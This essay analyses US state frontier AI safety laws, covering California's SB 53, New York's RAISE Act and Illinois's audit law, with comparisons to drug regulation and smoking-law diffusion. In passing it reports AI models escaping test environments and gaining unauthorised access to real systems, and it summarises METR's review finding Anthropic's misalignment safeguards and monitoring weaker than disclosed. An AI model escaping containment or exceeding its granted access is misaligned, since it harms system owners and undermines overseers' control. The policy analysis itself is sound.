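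In November California published recommendations that go well beyond monitoring. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

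If the Legislature passes these proposals in 2027, a strong law will have followed SB 53 within two years. But the public evidence came from a hacking victim, journalists and companies that chose to disclose more than SB 53 required. The Office of Emergency Services helped prepare the recommendations, and the confidential reports it receives may have influenced them, though the governor's announcement cites no such reports.

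SB 53, California's AI safety law, may have helped the case for stronger regulation by visibly failing to cover the hack. Once an official had explained why the law did not apply, legislators had a specific gap to close. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, preferred SB 53 to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* had anticipated something like this, warning that legislators might turn to stricter measures if the required reports became a formality. This route to stronger regulation resembles the one Jacobs and Weaver described, in which discontent with a weak law creates an opening for change. It can work even if the law produces no useful data.

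### What outside readers found in a safety report

A document can contain useful evidence that only an expert reader will notice. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a long *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report's contents list breaks the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it occurred.

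METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mostly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

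That difference would matter to anyone writing a rule, even though Anthropic and METR both considered the risk low. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a legislature could require other developers to adopt them. If the models are merely too weak, the risk may rise with the next model, and copying the safeguards might not prevent it.

METR also read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a detailed public disclosure can still give even careful readers too favourable an impression.

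Anthropic produced this report under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, not a full argument of this kind or access for an outside reviewer. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic used that kind of control more heavily in November. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's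 early warning threshold. Legislators can read that conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

A company can uncover problems while preparing material for an outsider. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic identified records the search had missed and found a fourth case in them. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A legal duty to report known incidents would not have revealed the fourth case until Anthropic looked for it.

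### Are the frameworks comparable enough to support a rule?

The Legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the copy of the bill in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the law standardises only the topics that a developer's framework covers. Under each topic, developers simply explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

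| Disclosure duty | What companies report | Who reports | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical released | About 20,000 plants in its first years | Everyone |
| Mortgage disclosure after 1989 | Each application and decision, with race, sex and income | More than 9,000 lenders in 1990 | Everyone, without applicants' names |
| Trans fat label | Grams per serving | Most makers of packaged food | Everyone |
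| SB 53 | Their own account of risks and safeguards, and certain incidents | Roughly five to eight companies for the heaviest duties | Everyone for frameworks, officials for incidents and internal risks |

Outsiders could use the older data to add up releases, calculate refusal rates or compare two packets of biscuits. They cannot do this with safety frameworks, because one company's "high" cyber risk may be another's "medium", and the two may test for it differently. There are also too few developers for statistics to reveal much, so analysts have to read each framework closely and ask questions.

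They also cannot request the most sensitive material, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on CounselStack. State officials may pass some of these documents to the Legislature, so legislators could still learn from them. But nobody outside government could analyze SB 53's incident reports the way Dedman analyzed mortgage data.

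The frameworks still allow some comparisons. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. A legislator could cite this finding to argue for a legal pause requirement without knowing exactly how dangerous each company's models were.

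METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to providing comparable data. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. An outside assessor can ask every company the same questions, whereas each company chooses what its own framework emphasises. But participation was voluntary, and a developer with worse practices would have had more reason to refuse.

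Developers' frameworks are probably comparable enough to support a rule about procedures. If the best ones describe round-the-clock monitoring of models in training, a legislature could require every large developer to do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and found that all of them included risk assessment and risk reduction. The developers' frameworks would be a poor basis for a numerical limit, such as the highest acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because developers do not all measure that chance the same way.

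The 1990 air law offers a model for a rule based on existing practice. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, it required the EPA to set limits at least as strict as the average achieved by the best five. Regulators only had to find out which plants polluted least, without first working out a safe level of pollution. An AI regulator could require every large developer to match the best existing safeguards, if outside testing showed which ones worked. Without such testing, it would have to rank companies by their own descriptions of their safeguards. A developer that expected its most ambitious promises to become legal minimums would then have a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

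## Whether the first laws build agencies able to enforce stronger ones

A state needs people who can tell which safeguards work if it wants to make every developer match the best existing ones. These people are part of its administrative capacity, which is the staff, expertise, money and legal powers it uses to apply laws.

A law that gives a few officials a narrow task, such as receiving incident reports, can prepare them to enforce stronger laws. They learn the field, collect information that nobody else in government has, and notice harms they have no authority to address. They then ask the legislature for more authority, and if they have done the first job well, legislators have some reason to trust them with more.

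Martha Derthick described an agency of this kind in *Policymaking for Social Security* (1979). Officials who ran the American pension scheme largely set the agenda of the advisory councils that reviewed it, and they pushed for expansion in small steps. In 1954 Congress let workers who became disabled keep their pension rights, but paid them nothing. This required a system for deciding who counted as disabled, and once that system existed, Congress added cash payments in 1956 for disabled workers aged 50 and over. Drug regulation is a closer comparison for AI, because Social Security had the support of millions of grateful recipients, which no AI office will have.

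### Drug regulation from 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false promises of a cure. Congress amended the act the next year to cover those promises, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

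The officials who brought these cases learned where the law was weak. By 1933 they worked for the FDA, and helped draft a replacement bill. They also put together an exhibition of dangerous products that companies could legally sell, which became known as the Chamber of Horrors. Four years later, Congress had still not passed the bill.

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not checked whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. FDA inspectors could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In its report to Congress on the deaths, the government asked for control over new drugs. In June 1938 Congress passed an act that required companies to show the FDA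 that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces what the agency did with this power in *Reputation and Power* (2010). FDA reviewers came to believe that they could not judge whether a drug was safe enough without knowing whether it worked, and they increasingly asked companies for evidence of both. Meanwhile Senator Estes Kefauver was promoting a bill for stricter regulation, but his colleagues had badly weakened it by the summer of 1962. That July, Americans learned that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling its maker that the application was incomplete. Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In October Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective. In Carpenter's account, this partly wrote the FDA's existing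 practice into law.

Disasters best explain when Congress acted, since both bills were in trouble until a disaster occurred. The agency's earlier work helps explain what Congress passed. It also helps explain why the United States largely escaped the second disaster, because Kelsey was using a power that the FDA had gained after the first. So the drug case supports a limited version of the ratchet argument, in which experienced officials have a proposal ready when an accident makes legislators willing to listen. It gives much less reason to expect that officials could win stronger powers without an accident, since moving from honest labels to safety reviews took 32 years and a mass poisoning.

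### What the three states have created

California has divided the work among existing departments. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two budget requests for SB 53, for the fiscal year starting in July 2026, six months after developers' duties began. The emergency office, which would have about 1,900 positions in all, would get two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53. The attorney general's department would get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling slightly in later years. In May, a subcommittee of the committee approved both requests by two votes to one.

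Ten officials might be enough to oversee roughly five to eight large developers. But it is unclear from the budget summaries whether any of the ten would be AI specialists, and the attorney general may well hire mostly lawyers.

Even so, California has begun to follow the pattern of the drug case. Its emergency office helped prepare the state's November recommendations for stricter rules, which also followed an alarming incident, the Hugging Face hack.

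New York is setting up a specialised regulator, a new office within its Department of Financial Services (DFS). Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives the office several things that California's officials lack:

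- It can write rules to carry out the law, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.
- It must report each year from 2028 to the governor and legislative leaders, with any changes to the law that it recommends.
- It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts.
- Large developers pay its running costs between them.

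The office could therefore demand more detailed disclosures without waiting for the legislature, but its rulemaking power probably does not let it limit which models a company may release. For more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident, the attorney general has to sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final text also omits a yearly independent audit that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had listed among the act's requirements, so the office will have to check developers' claims without one.

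The law sets no budget or headcount for the office, and there seems to be no public figure for either. DFS as a whole is large, with 1,441 staff and $471 million in the governor's budget of early 2025, according to PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by a state employees' union.

DFS has built up expertise in new industries before. It hired more than 60 virtual currency specialists in four years and formed a team to regulate pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Governor Hochul Announces Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris to Depart*. Asrow (2026), the department's acting head, told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that the virtual currency team had tripled in size under her and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Both accounts come from state officials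 describing their own successes. DFS could also keep a cryptocurrency company out of New York, whereas the AI office has no comparable power over a developer that files its paperwork and pays its share.

Hochul has also proposed a separate office to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Asrow described it as a stand-alone office with support from DFS. If both offices open, they may compete for the same few experts.

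Illinois's emergency management agency will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue. The agency will charge large developers for its costs, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Neither law firm gives a budget or headcount.

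| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in DFS | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Staff | 10 positions requested | No figure found | No figure found |
| AI specialists | Not specified | No figure found | No figure found |
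| Yearly budget | About $2.8 million requested | No figure found | No figure found |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through the General Fund | Large developers | Large developers |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |

New York's design looks most likely to produce a stronger regulator. The same officials will read the reports, write the rules and recommend changes, and legislators can enlarge the office without taking money from schools or prisons. But the office has not opened yet, and it will achieve little if DFS cannot recruit people who understand frontier models.

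States can rely on the federal government for some expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. States can use the evaluations and guidance it publishes, but they cannot make the center share confidential results or test a model that worries them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

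New York City already has an AI law, Local Law 144, that relies on published audits and a small enforcement effort. It covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities at different rates. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

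The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that, in one test, the comptroller's auditors repeated the department's review of bias audits published by 32 companies. The department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. In another test, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, which relied on complaints to find violations.

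The 17 problems were potential violations that no court has ruled on. Still, both teams reviewed the same documents, so missing information cannot explain a gap that large. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller blamed poor procedures. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have supplied the expertise it lacked.

The department may also have looked at too few employers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published bias audits for only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) had collected 116 audits by November 2024, and they described extensive difficulties in finding them and extracting the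 data.

A frontier AI office can name every company it regulates, which makes its job easier in one respect, but its judgements are harder. A city official could check a bias audit against a list of required statistics, whereas deciding whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework in February 2026 meant interpreting an ambiguous sentence about a model's abilities.

### Can a weak office do harm?

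New York City offers little evidence so far that an underfunded office's public failure will discredit regulation and make the next law harder to pass. After the failure became public, the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, and DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

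The comptroller made that possible by checking the city's work. The frontier laws do not require anyone to repeat a sample of the state's reviews, so a similar failure by California or New York State could go unnoticed until a serious accident.

An inexperienced agency can also discredit regulation by enforcing the wrong things. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration opened in 1971 and quickly adopted thousands of existing industry standards, including one on the shape of toilet seats. Employers ridiculed the agency, and Congress stopped it from enforcing its rules on most small farms. In 1978 the agency withdrew more than 900 standards. An AI office that punished developers for trivial omissions in their transparency reports could provoke similar opposition without improving safety.

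The more worrying possibility is that officials come to see risks the way the companies do. Political scientists call this "capture", and it can happen without corruption. Officials who learn about frontier models mainly from five to eight developers will tend to adopt those developers' assumptions about what is dangerous and what is practical. Some officials will also have worked for a developer or will hope to work for one.

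The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing made the plane's flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA was an experienced agency with far more engineers than any state AI office is likely to have.

The FDA also depended on companies for its data, but Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market because she could demand more evidence before approving it. Under the frontier laws, an official who doubts a developer's risk summary cannot delay the model's release. State offices can also learn of problems from the public in California and New York, and from whistleblowers in California and Illinois, but these reports are no substitute for the power to test a model or require someone else to test it.

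### Private auditors

From 2028, private auditors will do some of this checking in Illinois. Each year they must assess whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

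Using private auditors adds capacity quickly, because audit firms can pay specialists more than a state can, but those salaries may leave the state without specialists of its own. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since financial auditors tend to lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers tend to lack audit experience. The government also won't learn much of what the auditors learn, because they can read unredacted documents while the state receives only a redacted copy of their report.

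New York City relied on private auditors whose work its officials could not judge. Employers hired the auditors and published the results, but the city department still missed most of the potential problems.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also affects how accurate an audit is. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 of these plants and published the results in 2013. Auditors hired by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the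 plants then cut their pollution.

The Illinois law bans tying auditors' pay to the results of their audits, but developers will still choose their auditors and can replace one who is too strict. The state already plans to collect fees from the same companies. It could collect the audit fees as well and assign the auditors itself, though legislators would probably have to amend the law first. It would also need a few experts on staff to repeat some of the auditors' checks.

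## How frontier AI laws have spread between American states

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest case so far of a state going further than California's SB 53. Whether SB 53 helped bring it about depends on how laws spread between governments, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Weak laws can spread as easily as strong ones, so diffusion could either strengthen regulation over time or keep it from getting stronger.

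### Why governments copy each other's laws

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how rules against smoking spread among the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms of diffusion and measured how each one changed the odds that a city would adopt a rule in a given year (the chance that it would divided by the chance that it would not).

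| Mechanism | How it works | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials see that a policy has succeeded elsewhere | Up 49% when rules cover another 10% of the state's population |
| Competition | Officials fear losing business to nearby cities without the rule | Down 14% with three equally large neighbours that lack the rule, compared with having no near neighbours |
| Imitation | Officials want their city to resemble a bigger one | Tripled when the nearest bigger city has the rule |
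| Coercion | A higher government restricts what the city can do | Down 94% when a state law preempts local rules |

The mechanisms overlap, because a small city can both learn from a big neighbour and imitate it. When Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms together, imitation had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds of adoption by about 1.6. That effect also faded within a couple of years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer.

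A state learns from another state's law when it acts on the law's results, and imitates when it copies the law because the other state passed it. By this test, New York did not learn from the results of California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing to bring it close to SB 53, whose duties did not begin until January 1, 2026. She could have learned that the governor of a large state had signed such a law without driving the industry away, but not whether the law made anyone safer.

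A rule in a large market can also spread without another government acting. This is often called the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. A company that cannot afford to leave California may find it cheaper to follow the state's rule everywhere. It then has little reason to resist a matching law in another state, and some reason to want one, since it would also bind its rivals.

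This effect is unusually strong for published safety frameworks. Once a developer has put its framework online to satisfy California, people in Ohio can read it too. A second state's law therefore creates little extra work for the developer, but it also adds little unless it requires more than California's does. Incident reports, however, go confidentially to California officials, so other states still gain from requiring their own.

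### Snowball or pressure valve?

The closest direct test of whether early laws help or hinder later ones is a study of smoking rules. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) examined whether city rules made a statewide law more or less likely. City rules might create a "snowball" if state legislators see that the rules are popular and workable. Or they might act as a "pressure valve" if the people who most wanted a rule stop campaigning once their own city has one.

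The study covered all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. Shipan and Volden examined three kinds of state law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. For each kind of law, they recorded whether a state adopted its first such law in a given year, and dropped the state from the data for that kind of law after it did. This left 2,256 observations. They estimated how the odds of adoption varied with the share of the state's population that local rules already covered, allowing for factors such as smoking rates, tobacco farming, lobbying and the government's ideology.

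On average, local rules made no clear difference. The average concealed two opposite effects, which depended on how professional the state's legislature was. The study used a score that compares legislators' pay, staff and time in session with those of Congress, which scores 1. The average state scored about 0.2. The estimated effect of local coverage on the logarithm of the odds was:

effect = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism score

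A negative effect means that local rules made a state law less likely. The effect turns positive at a score of 0.32, though the estimates are uncertain near that point. Shipan and Volden were 90% confident that the pressure valve dominated below 0.20, which covered just over half the states, and that the snowball dominated above 0.52. They got similar results when they used legislators' pay alone, as their figures for restaurant laws show.

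| Legislators' yearly pay, in 2000 dollars | Yearly chance of a state restaurant law with no local rules | Yearly chance when local rules cover half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Close to 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

If the yearly chance stayed at 16%, a state would have about an 83% chance of passing the law within ten years, compared with about 18% if it stayed at 2%.

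Well-paid legislators with large staffs have time to study what cities have done, and many want a record they can use to run for higher office. Part-time legislators with few staff are more likely to decide that the cities have dealt with the problem. Strong campaign groups had a similar effect. Where health organisations were among the ten most influential lobbies in a state, each extra 1% of the population under local rules raised the odds of a state law by just over 2%. Where they were not in the top 20, each extra 1% lowered the odds by more than 3%. But when Shipan and Volden examined the three kinds of law separately, this second pattern was statistically clear only for restrictions on cigarette sales.

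The study is good evidence that both sides of the argument over weak AI laws describe a real effect, and that the outcome depends on who is there to take up the next bill. But it has two limits. Professional legislatures are concentrated in large, rich states, which may differ from other states in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also counted whether a state passed any law of a given kind, not how strong the law was. Some of the state laws stopped cities from regulating further, which the tobacco industry encouraged as a way to block strict local rules. Early laws could therefore lead to later ones that limit further regulation.

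Shipan and Volden thought the pressure valve could work only between levels of government, since a law in one state cannot relieve pressure in another. That is true of smoking, because a ban in Illinois does not protect a waiter in Indiana. It is less true of frontier AI, because every state is dealing with the same few developers, and anything California makes them publish or do may protect people elsewhere. A legislator in Indiana could reasonably conclude that California's requirements already protect people in Indiana.

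In the smoking data, for a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a restriction raised the odds of a similar law by 59%. Frontier AI laws have not spread between neighbouring states, as California, New York and Illinois do not border one another.

### What a debate in Congress does to the states

States also respond to Congress, even when it passes no law. *Top-Down Federalism* (McCann, Shipan and Volden, 2015) counted 98 days of congressional hearings and 403 bills on tobacco and health between 1975 and 2000, then tested whether states were more likely to restrict smoking in the year after Congress had been active on the issue.

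Activity in Congress again had no clear effect on average, but the effect again varied with how professional a state's legislature was. In states with the most professional legislatures, one additional four-day congressional hearing was associated with about 50% higher odds of a restaurant law the following year. In states with the least professional ones, such as New Hampshire and South Dakota, more activity in Congress made a restaurant law less likely, probably because legislators expected Congress to handle a contentious problem. Debate in Congress had a stronger positive effect where health groups employed a large share of the state's lobbyists.

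McCann and colleagues also found that states and Congress tended to act in the same year, which suggests that both were responding to the same events. They tried to separate the effect of shared events from Congress's influence by looking at the previous year's hearings and bills, but could not rule out a common cause.

The first frontier AI laws fit this pattern. California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures, and all three acted while Congress was debating AI. But much of that debate was about whether to stop states from regulating AI, while the hearings on smoking were mostly about what governments should do about smoking. Some state legislators might respond to a threat of preemption by waiting, and others by acting while they still can.

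### How New York's law was cut back

New York's RAISE Act became weaker in two stages, and SB 53 can explain only the second.

As introduced in March 2025, the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and would have protected whistleblowers. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill that June, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, explained that New York's labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Legislators also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm done by someone else. The New York State Senate's original text would have counted such harm if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. The version they passed also required that the developer could reasonably have foreseen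 and prevented it. New York made these changes before there was a finished California law to copy, since Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September.

The bill that reached Hochul was still much stronger than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill covered some smaller models trained to reproduce a frontier model's abilities, which is called distillation.

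New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState says she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the release ban, the general duty to use safeguards, the testing records and the coverage of distilled models. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

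A less obvious loss was the broader definition of an incident. The June text would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, whenever the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The New York State Senate (2026) replaced this with SB 53's definition, under which most events count only if someone is killed or injured.

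The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's law, and New York's was not yet in force. If Hochul had signed the June text unchanged in December 2025, it would have taken effect about three months later, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to New York within 72 hours.

The rewrite also strengthened New York's June bill in some ways. It lowered the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to California's 50, required smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports, and required large ones to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also added the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, says the result differs from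 California's law in a few important ways, partly because of this office.

SB 53 probably determined how far the second round of cuts weakened New York's bill, even if it did not prompt them. *The new frontier*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, calls New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. Another IAPP article, Caitlin Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, offers a competing explanation, that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Both explanations can be right. When the industry pressed Hochul for cuts, SB 53 gave her a finished alternative that another Democratic governor had signed, so she could weaken the bill without having to defend a text of her own.

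The Carnegie Endowment views the same events more favourably, because New York harmonised its law with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules. This helps developers, and it may have made the next state's bill easier to pass.

### What Illinois took from both

In May 2026 the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Illinois Senate Republicans, who are in the minority, told voters in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) that the law was modelled on similar laws in California and New York.

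The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk as the earlier California and New York laws do. Its whistleblower section follows California's, since New York's law has none. It takes from New York's law the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the higher fine for repeat violations, and the requirement that large developers file ownership statements and share the cost of running the scheme. Its annual audit revives an idea that legislators had removed from both earlier bills.

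| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, final | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
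| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rulemaking | No general power to add duties | No general power | Department of Financial Services, including further reporting requirements | No general power |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits in 2028 |

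Illinois also tried to protect its audits from a weaker federal rule. All three states may accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of their own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits. This stops Illinois officials from accepting a federal scheme without audits as equivalent, though it would not help if Congress overrode the state's law.

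The shared template therefore seems to have weakened New York's law and then helped Illinois pass a stricter one. Illinois legislators did not have to argue again over which companies to cover or what counts as a catastrophe, so they could concentrate on what to add. The audit requirement is evidence that early laws lead to stronger ones, since Illinois added it while reusing most of the earlier laws' provisions.

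Illinois's law also has the template's weaknesses. SB 315 repeats SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Pritzker signed the bill ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack that exposed the definition's main gap. To require developers to report a similar escape in future, all three states will have to amend their laws.

Illinois's audits also probably do not make up for the loss of New York's release ban. The two states regulate the same companies, so a rule in either state could protect people in both. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows the framework it wrote for itself. The ban would have set a limit that developers did not write, though New York would have found it hard to prove that a risk was "unreasonable".

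The three laws may have been planned together. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as apparently coordinated on purpose, with transparency in California, an oversight office in New York and audits in Illinois. At least one advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, worked on both the California and Illinois laws. If the same people planned to win one piece in each state, the sequence shows their persistence and skill, but is weaker evidence that SB 53 itself made Illinois more willing to act. The New York sponsors fought the cuts to their bill, which suggests that any plan was not very closely coordinated.

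### Why a company might support a stricter law

OpenAI's backing is another explanation for the near-unanimous votes in Illinois, since cautious legislators find it much easier to vote for a bill that a leading developer endorses. MultiState writes of the company that "a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart" and explicitly supported the effort.

That support has several possible motives. OpenAI already had to comply with most of the same rules in California, so the Illinois law added little apart from the audit. Under its "reverse federalism" strategy, the company wanted states to adopt matching laws, and it may have accepted the audit to keep the other rules the same. It may also have expected the bill to pass anyway and preferred to be seen supporting it. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability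 for catastrophic harm if they published safety documents. This makes it less likely that the company had simply come to favor strict regulation.

SB 53 may have contributed to most of these motives by making further laws cheaper to comply with or by persuading OpenAI that state regulation was unavoidable. If so, company support is one of the ways the first law helped the third, not a competing cause. But if companies support a law because it resembles earlier ones, that support could disappear when a state tries something new. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training, which suggests that it will sometimes support going beyond existing laws, at least after a serious incident of its own.

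Illinois also had less to lose than the other two states. Most of the major developers are in California, and Hochul worried that New York would lose part of the AI economy if its law was strict. Illinois has no comparable group of frontier developers, so it could set a stricter rule whose cost would fall mostly on companies elsewhere. In Shipan and Volden's terms, Illinois faced weak competition from other states. If this explains why Illinois required audits, other states without large AI developers should find it easy to do the same.

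### The bills that did not pass

So far, no frontier AI law has spread from one American state to another. A fair test of whether these laws spread has to include the states where similar bills failed, because a list of only the laws that passed will always suggest that they are spreading.

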